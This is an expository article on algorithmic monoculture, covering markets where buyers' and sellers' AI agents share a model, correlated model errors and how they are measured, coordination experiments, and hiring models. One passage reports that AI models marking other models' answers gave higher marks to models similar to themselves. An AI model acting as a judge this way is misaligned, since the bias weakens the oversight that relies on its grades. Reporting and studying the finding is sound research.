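# Algorithmic monoculture in markets where buyers and sellers use the same AI models

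## What it means for buyers and sellers to share a model

Suppose a bakery sells a used delivery van to a florist, and each leaves the bargaining to an AI agent. The agents come from different software companies, but both companies rent the same AI model, so one model in effect works out what the van is worth for both the seller and the buyer. This is a small case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. The best-known work on the subject concerns employers, who are all on one side of a market. Agents that buy and sell for people can bring monoculture to both sides at once, which raises questions about prices, fairness and the stability of financial markets.

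A foundation model, or base model, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other firms adapt to many uses. An agent, here, is an AI system that acts in a market for a person or firm, for example by bidding, bargaining or choosing a supplier. Thousands of agents with different names, instructions and owners can run on the same foundation model, so the bakery and the florist would probably never notice that they share one. The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, where decision-makers rely on different, independently made algorithms.

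Price discovery is the process by which trading turns scattered information and valuations into a price. It works best when traders know different things, or at least make different errors. Systemic risk is the risk that many participants fail or sell together and so damage the whole market.

Monoculture is a farming term for growing a single crop, which a single disease can then wipe out. Computer security researchers borrowed it to describe networks in which every machine runs the same software and so has the same weak points. In 1989 Clifford Stoll wrote about the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program. He credited the variety of machines on the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, with limiting the infection to a couple of thousand computers out of fifty thousand. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to decision-making algorithms. They proved that firms can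 each prefer a shared, more accurate ranking of candidates and still make worse hires overall.

### Who shares the model

"Sharing a model" can describe three rather different situations, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The agents on one side of a market may share a model while those on the other side do not. If every employer in a city screens applications with the same algorithm, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. This is called outcome homogenization, which means that the same person gets the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. If all the sellers of a product set their prices with one model, the worry is that they will stop undercutting each other and their customers will pay higher prices.

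The two parties to a single deal may share a model, as the bakery and the florist do. This case is unusual because their interests are opposed. Bargaining normally gives each side a check on the other, since a seller who overrates a van sooner or later meets a buyer who does not. A shared model weakens that check, even if both agents bargain hard, because both can make the same mistake. That mistake could favour either owner at the other's expense, and neither can easily see it.

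Buyers and sellers may also all use the same model. Then no one has an independent view that could correct a wrong price, and if the model's output about a piece of news is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake at the same time. Systemic risk is most obvious in this case, but many sellers using one model could be enough to create it if buyers are slow to step in.

How good a deal made with a shared model looks also depends on what it is compared with. The van deal may look poor compared with a deal between two independent, equally good models, but fine compared with one between two hurried shopkeepers who guess.

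### What correlated errors do to a price

The basic mathematics is short, and it applies whichever agents share the model. Take N agents who all estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is right on average and has variance σ², so that σ, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical error. For any two agents the errors have correlation ρ: at ρ = 0 one agent's mistake carries no information about another's, and at ρ = 1 the mistakes are identical. The variance of the average of the N estimates is then

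ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/N

Each agent's error has a part common to all the agents, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging across N agents divides the variance of the private part by N but leaves the common part unchanged, because every agent has it. ρσ² is therefore a risk floor, the part of the group's error that remains however many agents join. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation study of AI wealth advisers, Kohli (2026) takes the phrase "risk floor" from earlier work by Ross and colleagues on trading by language models.

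A head count is often easier to think with than a variance. The effective number of independent agents is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

N_eff is the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the N correlated ones. Dividing σ² by N_eff gives the variance above. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a million agents carry as much information as ten independent ones at ρ = 0.1, and as much as two at ρ = 0.5.

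In a hypothetical sale, an item is worth 100. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent each estimate its worth with a standard deviation of 10, and the price is the midpoint of their estimates. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error in the price is 10√((1+ρ)/2), and the typical gap between the two estimates is 10√(2(1−ρ)).

| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of agents | Typical price error | Typical gap between the estimates |
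|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The price becomes modestly less accurate as the agents become more alike, because averaging only two estimates removes little error even when they are independent. The gap between their starting positions shrinks much more, which makes the price look more accurate than it is. When the agents are independent, the typical price error is half the typical gap, so someone who watches a run of deals can estimate the error from the gaps without knowing how good the agents are. At ρ = 0.7, the same rule gives an error of 3.9, when the true figure is 9.2. At ρ = 1, the gap is zero however good or bad the model is, so agreement between the parties is no longer evidence that the price is right. The bakery and the florist might well still take a quick, friendly settlement as a sign that both got a fair deal.

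Sharing a model is not always a mistake. A small gap presumably means less haggling and fewer failed deals, and the shared model may also be better than whatever it replaced. In the example, one model with a typical error below 7.1 would price the item more accurately than the average of two independent agents whose errors are 10 each. The shared model has to be more accurate in a larger market. To beat the average of a hundred independent traders' estimates, it would need a typical error below 1. A common model is therefore easier to justify for a single bargain than for an exchange, where the price is supposed to draw on many separate judgments.

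The example assumes that both agents are estimating the same number and that they split the difference honestly. Real buyers and sellers have different uses for a good, and they bluff. An auction price usually depends on the bids near the margin rather than on an average. Even when two agents share a model, ρ can be below 1, since their owners give them different instructions and private facts, and a model's answers usually contain some randomness. It can also be above 0 when the models come from rival companies, because in practice those models make many of the same mistakes.

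### How concentrated model use is

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek give economic reasons to expect that many agents will end up using a few models. Training a leading model is expensive but running it for one more customer costs very little, so a provider's average cost falls as it grows. Scarce talent, data and computing power keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek count systemic vulnerability among the dangers of a few models spreading through the whole economy, but they also see a possible benefit in concentration, because a producer with fewer rivals has less reason to rush out a product and skimp on safety research.

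Market shares give a rough estimate of how often a buyer and a seller would choose the same provider by chance. If both choose independently and in proportion to the shares, the probability is the sum of the squared shares. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure market concentration.

For consumers, the answer depends heavily on what one counts. According to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT accounted for 76.85% of referrals from AI chatbots to websites worldwide in April 2026, with Google's Gemini second at 9%. Together with the smaller chatbots' shares, these figures give an index of about 0.61. Kohli cites a later figure from the same firm, 80.5% for September, with an index of 0.66, and loosely describes it as chatbot usage. Statcounter counts clicks from chatbots to websites, and it leaves out Grok, which passes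 on no referral data.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower arrived at a much lower number. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports the firm's shares for the end of May 2026 as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, which give an index of about 0.3. These shares are consistent with the firm's counts of monthly users, so a person who opens Gemini once a month seems to count as much as one who uses ChatGPT all day. Counting sessions raises the figure again. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers an estimate for September 2026 that includes websites and apps across six chatbots. For web traffic alone, Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT at about 53%, down from about 76% a year earlier.

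ChatGPT leads on all these measures and has few major competitors. The OECD.AI team reported in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini account for essentially all web traffic to chatbots in the 37 countries it studied, because people who visit other chatbots almost always also visit one of those three.

Business figures are more relevant, since a firm that builds a bargaining agent will normally rent its model through an API, the interface by which one company's software calls another's. According to *2026* (2026), a yearly report on business AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a combined 95%. A year earlier, their shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, for a combined 88%. Kohli uses these older figures. By these figures, the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of API spending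 go to the same provider rose from about 28% to about 41% in a year.

The exact shares are uncertain. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and its 2026 survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers, all at US enterprises, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news report on the findings. For the previous edition, respondents reported what share of their AI workloads used each model, and the firm then weighted the answers by company size and checked them against public accounts (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025, in *2025*). The method is reasonable, but every step involves estimation. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% when its respondents were still looking ahead to 2026, while Menlo's figure for 2025 was 27%. Spending also understates the use of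 cheap models. In Menlo's 2026 report, open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

The effective number of agents depends only partly on providers' market shares. Kohli calculates it from the concentration index, the degree to which models from different providers agree, and the degree to which each client's circumstances shape the advice. With Kohli's settings for the last two, any number of AI wealth advisers count as about 2.0 independent investors at the September consumer shares and 2.7 at Menlo's 2025 business shares. The same formula gives about 2.4 for Menlo's 2026 shares and about 2.6 for Sensor Tower's user shares. Even perfect diversity of providers would raise the figure only to 3.5. These results depend on the settings, but they suggest that the number of providers is a poor measure of the number of independent opinions.

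All of these figures measure shares of use, not shares of market transactions. Most people who open a chatbot are not asking it to buy anything. Among businesses, Menlo Ventures found that coding tools and chatbots make up 76% of spending on AI applications, so the API totals may reflect programmers' preferences far more than purchasing departments' use. Agents do generate 80% of the traffic, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach hundreds of models, but those agents may not be running unsupervised. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used records from the corporate-card company Ramp to show that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. Agents working around the clock without human direction would have spread it more evenly over the week. The 41%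 is therefore at best a starting guess for how often a buyer's agent and a seller's agent share a provider. The true figure could be much higher in a trade where one software vendor supplies nearly everyone, but in many markets it must still be close to zero because at least one side has no agent.

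## How alike language models are, and how that is measured

Researchers have mostly measured how often language models from rival companies make the same mistakes by giving them multiple-choice exams, whose answers are easy to collect and mark.

The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a similar leaderboard at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand for comparison.

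The exam comparison used only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce 12.7% agreement, and the average was 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

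Having the same developer predicts some of this agreement. On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, the difference for models from the same company was only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Agreement there rose by over 5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and by more if the other model was also accurate. These characteristics explain between a third and three-fifths of the variation between pairs. Some of the rest is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, so either model would have been of little use as a second opinion on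 the other.

In the résumé ratings, two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65 between their deviations from the human rating. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. If a human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model looks too generous on it, which raises the correlation even if the models rated it accurately.

### Correcting for accuracy

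Raw agreement is a poor measure of how alike two models are because it mostly reflects accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. Two models that agree on nearly everything may therefore be near-copies or may both be accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that subtracts the agreement accuracy alone would produce:

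κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, on questions with m options, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(m−1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. κ is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, negative if they agree less often than that, and 1 if they always agree.

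Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 12. Their raw agreement is 81%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3%, so κ is (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), about 0.45. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate are much less alike, with a κ of 0, even though they agree on about 90% of questions.

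The first pair would score 75% on Kim and colleagues' measure, against a chance rate of 33%. If an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.5, so together they carry about as much information as 1.3 independent models. Unlike κ, this correlation treats two models as alike even when they are wrong in different ways. This matters for prices because if one agent overvalues a van and the other undervalues it, both are wrong, but their errors partly cancel.

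The full form of κ uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is then the chance that two answers, one drawn from each model's probabilities, match. Two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore count as nearly the same, which seems right. More strangely, two copies of a model that is completely undecided on every two-option question score 0.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ was higher among more accurate models, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests for the same link among simulated traders. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were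 more similar to them by this measure, after allowing for those models' accuracy.

### Whether hard questions explain the likeness

Two models can tend to miss the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and each model misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each model misses 45%. Within each half, the two models' mistakes are independent. Each model is wrong on 25% of the whole test, so if their mistakes were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 6.25% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 10.25%, and their error correlation is 0.21.

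*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

The models may still be alike, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so a blind spot they all share makes a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed hardly correlated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. They left the Helm case undecided, but took the Hugging Face results as evidence of some real monoculture, because the models there clustered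 more by developer and model family than by skill. They advise deciding beforehand which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Estimating question difficulty from a different set of models avoids part of the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) took this approach with newer models judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Controlling for difficulty, as estimated from small open-weight models, left the average correlation among leading models almost unchanged on one dataset, at 0.47, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is decent evidence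 against difficulty as the explanation, though the questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for leading models. Preference training, another possible cause, did not reproduce the effect.

Hossain and colleagues also found that using models from different companies added very little independence. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. The small models were more independent partly because they made many mistakes that the leading models didn't.

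The reason a question is hard also matters for prices. Agents valuing an unusual machine may err in different directions, so that their errors tend to cancel out in the average, or some feature of the machine may lead them all to overvalue it, which leaves the average too high. A measure that records only whether answers are right or wrong cannot distinguish these cases, but how often models give the same wrong answer provides some indication.

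Forecasts resemble prices more than exam answers do, because a forecast error has a direction and a size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and compares them with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human crowds. The gap is large, but a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions, because any two forecasts share some error when they are measured against the same outcome. For example, two people who know that a coin is fair will both forecast heads at 50%, and on every toss both will be off by half in the same direction.

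### When agents gain by matching or by differing

Many market decisions, such as which of several good suppliers to call first, have no single right answer. For these decisions, it matters whether agents make the same choice and whether they can avoid doing so when it would be harmful.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In the "picking" treatment, any valid answer would do. In the "coordination" treatment, a subject earned a reward only by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the "divergence" treatment only by giving a different one. People were paired with other people, and models with other models. The people could win a dollar, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. Each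 model answered each request 50 times in every treatment, with no memory of its earlier answers.

The agreement rate is the probability that two subjects give the same answer:

| Partners | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| A model and its copy | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for the similarity in the first column, which appears when models have no incentive to match or differ. Asked to name a car manufacturer, the models said Toyota 92% of the time, while people's most common answer, Ford, made up 29% of their responses. Strategic monoculture is similarity that responds to incentives. The number 1 made up about 6% of the models' answers when they could name any positive number, and 79% when they were rewarded for matching. The two kinds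 are connected, since pairs of models that agreed more when they had no incentive also agreed more in both of the other treatments.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with its copy 65% of the time in the picking treatment but only 11% in the treatment that rewarded differing. Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92% or 93% whatever the incentive. In all three treatments, every model agreed with its copy more often than people agreed with each other. The models tested were available in November 2025, and current ones may be better at the task.

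The columns are harder to compare because the instructions told the models to think thoroughly in the two treatments with incentives but not in the picking treatment. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking treatment for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Longer thinking, rather than the reward for differing, therefore accounts for some of the drop from 58% to 27%.

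The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood what to do. When the models were rewarded for giving different answers, most of their reasoning was about finding an obscure answer. That strategy is sensible against a stranger but works badly against a copy of the same model, which is likely to choose the same obscure answer.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to reduce these collisions:

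- **Randomising from a list.** They asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers, or all of them where there were fewer, and then to pick one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, down from 26% for the same models in the divergence treatment, and two different models agreed 3% of the time. Perfectly even draws would have matched about 2% of the time, so the models' random choices were far from random. If only one copy drew from its list while the other simply tried to differ, they agreed just 4% of the time.
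- **Temperature.** This setting controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The highest setting reduced agreement in all three treatments, so it helped when differing paid and hurt when matching paid. Even then, people remained better at differing.
- **Information about the partner.** Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its reasoning noticeably but reduced collisions by only 2 percentage points.
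- **Personas.** Models that played people of various ages, occupations and backgrounds behaved more like the human subjects, but copies still collided more often than people did. Across all pairs of models, personas did not reduce collisions, and they made matching harder.

The result for personas suggests that differences between owners may not be enough to make their agents behave differently. But real owners may differ in more than persona. They may also have different stock, budgets and deadlines, which the experiment did not test.

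### Why identical copies cannot reliably differ

Let pᵢ be the probability that one agent chooses option i, and qᵢ the probability that the other does. If they choose separately, they make the same choice with probability

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

When two copies of one model get the same input, the p's and q's are equal, and the sum becomes p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². If the model's choice involves no randomness, one option has a probability of 1, so the sum is 1 and the copies always collide. Better reasoning would not prevent this, because both copies would still choose the same option.

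The sum is smallest, at 1/n, when the copies spread their choices evenly over all n options. Two copies would then collide 1% of the time with a hundred equally good suppliers, and half the time with two. Improving the shared model could not lower that figure, but giving the copies different information can. If both copies know that the one with the lower account number takes the first supplier and the other takes the second, they never collide, even if they are otherwise identical and use no randomness. Ballestero and colleagues apply the same logic to employers, who hire better if their screening agents look at different parts of an application.

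*The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, shows how agents can fail to learn to make different choices, even when they are rewarded for doing so. The learning agents in the study start with identical parameters. Because the game looks the same from both sides, each learning step changes both agents in the same way, and they stay identical. They settle at the only equilibrium in which both use the same mixture of choices, where neither could gain by changing its own mixture alone. If there are two equally good suppliers, each agent picks one at random, and they collide half the time. This equilibrium is unstable in theory, since a difference of the right kind between the agents would grow and lead them towards dividing the suppliers between them, but identical agents have no difference to start from. Karuturi and colleagues also derive a minimum amount of diversity below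 which the agents remain trapped, and they call the resulting loss of welfare the "price of monoculture". Their experiments include language models in a repeated contest over a resource and firms that choose how much to produce.

The argument assumes that both agents learn the same thing at each step. Agents that learned separately from their own deals would have different experiences, which could break the tie. Many commercial agents presumably don't learn this way, because they run on rented models whose parameters the developer has fixed. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the term "symmetry trap" for a related failure, in which similar language-model agents act at once without communicating and cannot divide up targets they all want. Neither public roles nor the ordinary randomness in their answers was enough to make them choose different targets.

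### What a market operator can find out

The operator of an online marketplace might want to know how many independent opinions its prices reflect. To find out, it needs to measure the error correlation between agents, which requires questions with known answers. It could have the agents value goods whose condition has since become clear, or forecast delivery times for orders that have since arrived. For a one-off bargain, there may be no right price to compare with, and a later sale price is a doubtful substitute if agents using the same models set it. A correlation measured on used vans also may not hold for antique clocks.

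The operator can measure an agreement rate without knowing the right answers, by sending many agents the same request and counting the matches. This is the more useful measure when the concern is that agents will all choose one supplier or place their orders in the same minute, because the matching choices themselves cause the harm. The test has to include the real incentives, since the same models agreed with their copies 58% of the time in one treatment and 27% in another. The agreement rate is much less informative for valuations, because agents that agree may share an error.

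Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models a claim and its opposite in separate requests. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. An operator could ask agents whether a van is worth more than 8,000 and, separately, whether it is worth less. The method gives only a minimum for shared error, because it misses cases where both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

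Counting providers is easier than taking any of these measurements, but it measures neither errors nor choices. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgments. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. How often two models err together depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so adding a second model that errs independently but often gives little protection. The provider's name is more useful if the operator also knows the exact model and version, because the operator can then identify agents that are copies of one another. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, such copies made the same choice 27% of the time when differing was rewarded,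 compared with 8% for different models.

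## Employers who screen with one algorithm

In most research on hiring, the employers share an algorithm and the applicants have none. The usual comparison is with employers who each judge the applicants independently.

### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can see that value. Each firm ranks the candidates using either an algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it, or its own recruiter, who is less accurate but makes mistakes unrelated to anyone else's. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

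Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under two conditions, explained below, an algorithm can be more accurate than the firms' recruiters and still leave both firms with worse hires on average when both use it than when both use their recruiters. However accurate the recruiters are, such an algorithm exists, and each firm does better to use it whatever its rival does.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to an employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

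| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns. But when both firms choose it, each hires someone worth 123.6 on average, compared with 124.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the second hire. The firm that hires first does better with the algorithm, getting a candidate worth 147.2 on average, compared with 142.9 with a recruiter. The firm that hires second gets only 100 from the shared ranking, no more than from a candidate drawn at random, compared with 105.4 if both firms use recruiters. When the first firm passes over the best candidate, an independent recruiter would choose that candidate for the second firm 73% of the time, but the shared ranking lists them next only 68% of the time, because the same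 ranking wrongly placed someone else first.

The proof relies on two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, either ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. A firm hiring second therefore prefers an independent ranking to the one its rival used, if both are equally accurate. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

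If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it would rather use its own recruiter. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm does equally well with either. But using a recruiter against a rival's algorithm is worth less to the firm than using one against a rival's recruiter, so both firms would be better off if both used recruiters. This remains true if the algorithm improves slightly more, even though it is then strictly the better choice for each firm.

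The theorem guarantees that such a trap exists, but the range of accuracies that produce it can be narrow. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, the firms gain by sharing the algorithm.

### What the second document adds

Ballestero and colleagues give an example with many applicants, half of them highly productive. Two firms each have enough jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Everyone applies to both firms, and applicants are equally likely to prefer either. Each firm has an AI agent that scores applicants by reading either their CVs or their letters. Either way, the score is the applicant's productivity, 1 or 0, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the agents read different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the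 same documents.

When both agents read the same documents, the firms give each applicant the same score and make offers to the same half of the applicants, those who score above 0.5. That half includes 69% of highly productive applicants and 31% of less productive ones. When the agents read different documents, each applicant has two chances at an offer, so the firms have to raise the cutoff to about 1.05 to avoid hiring too many people. Each firm then makes offers to 48% of highly productive applicants and 15% of less productive ones. Overall, 73% of highly productive applicants and 27% of less productive ones get at least one offer, so the firms separate the two groups better than when the agents read the same documents.

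The two documents are equally informative, so the loss comes entirely from leaving one of them unread. With 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, the loss is about 19 highly productive hires. If both firms read both documents and averaged the scores, 76% of their hires would be highly productive, even though the firms would again agree about every applicant. Agreement between employers does no harm here if they use all the information available to them.

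### Who gets the jobs

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the analysis to many firms and to applicants who care where they work. An applicant has a true value v, and a firm sees only v plus some noise. Under monoculture all the firms see the same noisy score, and under polyculture each firm's noise is independent. In equilibrium every firm has the same bar, P, and offers a job to everyone above it, and applicants accept their favourite offer. An applicant therefore gets a job if

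- v + X > P under monoculture, where X is the shared noise
- v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P under polyculture, where X₁ to Xₘ are the noise terms at the m firms.

The cutoff score for being hired, P, is higher under polyculture, where each firm scores applicants separately, because applicants have more chances to clear it. As the number of firms grows, the market comes close to hiring exactly the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm's scores are. The highest of many noisy scores is quite predictable, so applicants' best scores line up with their true values. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score, so extra firms add no information and the errors remain.

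This result holds when the noise follows a normal distribution or another in which extreme errors are very rare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a later proof by Peng and Garg that the result reverses when extreme errors are common. A good applicant's best score is then mostly luck, and with enough independent firms, every applicant has the same chance of a job.

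Applicants as a group do better under monoculture in this model. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work either way. But under monoculture, anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take their first choice. In Ballestero and colleagues' example, everyone hired gets their preferred firm if the agents read the same documents, compared with about 63% if they read different ones.

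Monoculture hurts good applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates. If enough firms screened independently, at least one would almost certainly notice these applicants, but under monoculture they may find no job. Weaker applicants whom the algorithm overrates take their places. For some good applicants, monoculture improves the chance of getting their favourite job but reduces the chance of getting any job. Whether they would prefer monoculture depends on how much they fear unemployment.

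Sending more applications helps only under polyculture, where each one brings a new, independent score. Under monoculture, applicants need only apply to their favourite firm, because every other firm would give them the same score. This is an advantage of monoculture when some people can afford more applications than others. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions, where one application can cost 100 dollars and students who sent 15 or more were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Under polyculture, students who apply widely can take places from better students who applied to fewer colleges, so the colleges lose some of the benefit of judging independently.

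In simulations, these results also held when applicants largely agreed about which firms were best. The model assumes that all firms want the same qualities in applicants. If they wanted different qualities, a single ranking would probably serve them worse, because it would ignore what makes an applicant suitable for a particular job.

### A limit on the employers' loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms that choose their rankings selfishly get at least half the total value from their hires that they could have got by cooperating. This holds in any equilibrium, meaning any set of choices where no firm gains by changing its ranking alone. The price of anarchy, which is the total value under the best possible choice of rankings divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is therefore at most 2. The result covers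 any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings.

The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. In equilibrium, some of the candidates a firm would hire in the best arrangement may already have been hired by other firms. If these candidates account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the equilibrium is worth at least half as much, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in candidates still available when the firm's turn comes. If a firm switched to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, it would do at least as well, on average, as if it had hired those candidates. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium must be worth more than half as much as the best arrangement.

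The bound requires the rankings to satisfy a condition the paper calls stochastic consistency. If every other candidate's place is fixed, the better of any two candidates must be at least as likely as the other to take the higher of the two remaining places. The Mallows model meets this condition, and so does ranking candidates by their value plus independent normal noise. As in the original model, the firms agree about what makes a candidate valuable, take turns in random order and hire one person each.

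Robert Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". The bound alone is weak support, since it allows a market to lose nearly half its potential value, and they show that some markets come arbitrarily close to losing half. But the examples above suggest that typical losses are much smaller. In the three-candidate example, the equilibrium is worth only about 1.4% less than the best arrangement, in which one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter. Firms also have a reason to leave a bad monoculture, as Hedden and Raghavan argue, because a firm with new information can hire good candidates whom its competitors overlook.

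The assumption of stochastic consistency matters most when the shared algorithm has a blind spot. An algorithm that regularly ranks good candidates with career gaps below worse candidates without them violates the assumption. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues show that the bound loosens gradually as such violations grow, and that no bound holds if they are unlimited. The price of anarchy measures only the value employers get, so it doesn't depend on whether the same candidates lose out every year.

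### How to measure rejection everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of outcome homogenization that looks at the market from the applicant's side. It compares how often every employer rejects the same person with how often that would happen if the employers' decisions were independent:

H = (share of people whom every employer rejects) / (product of the employers' rejection rates)

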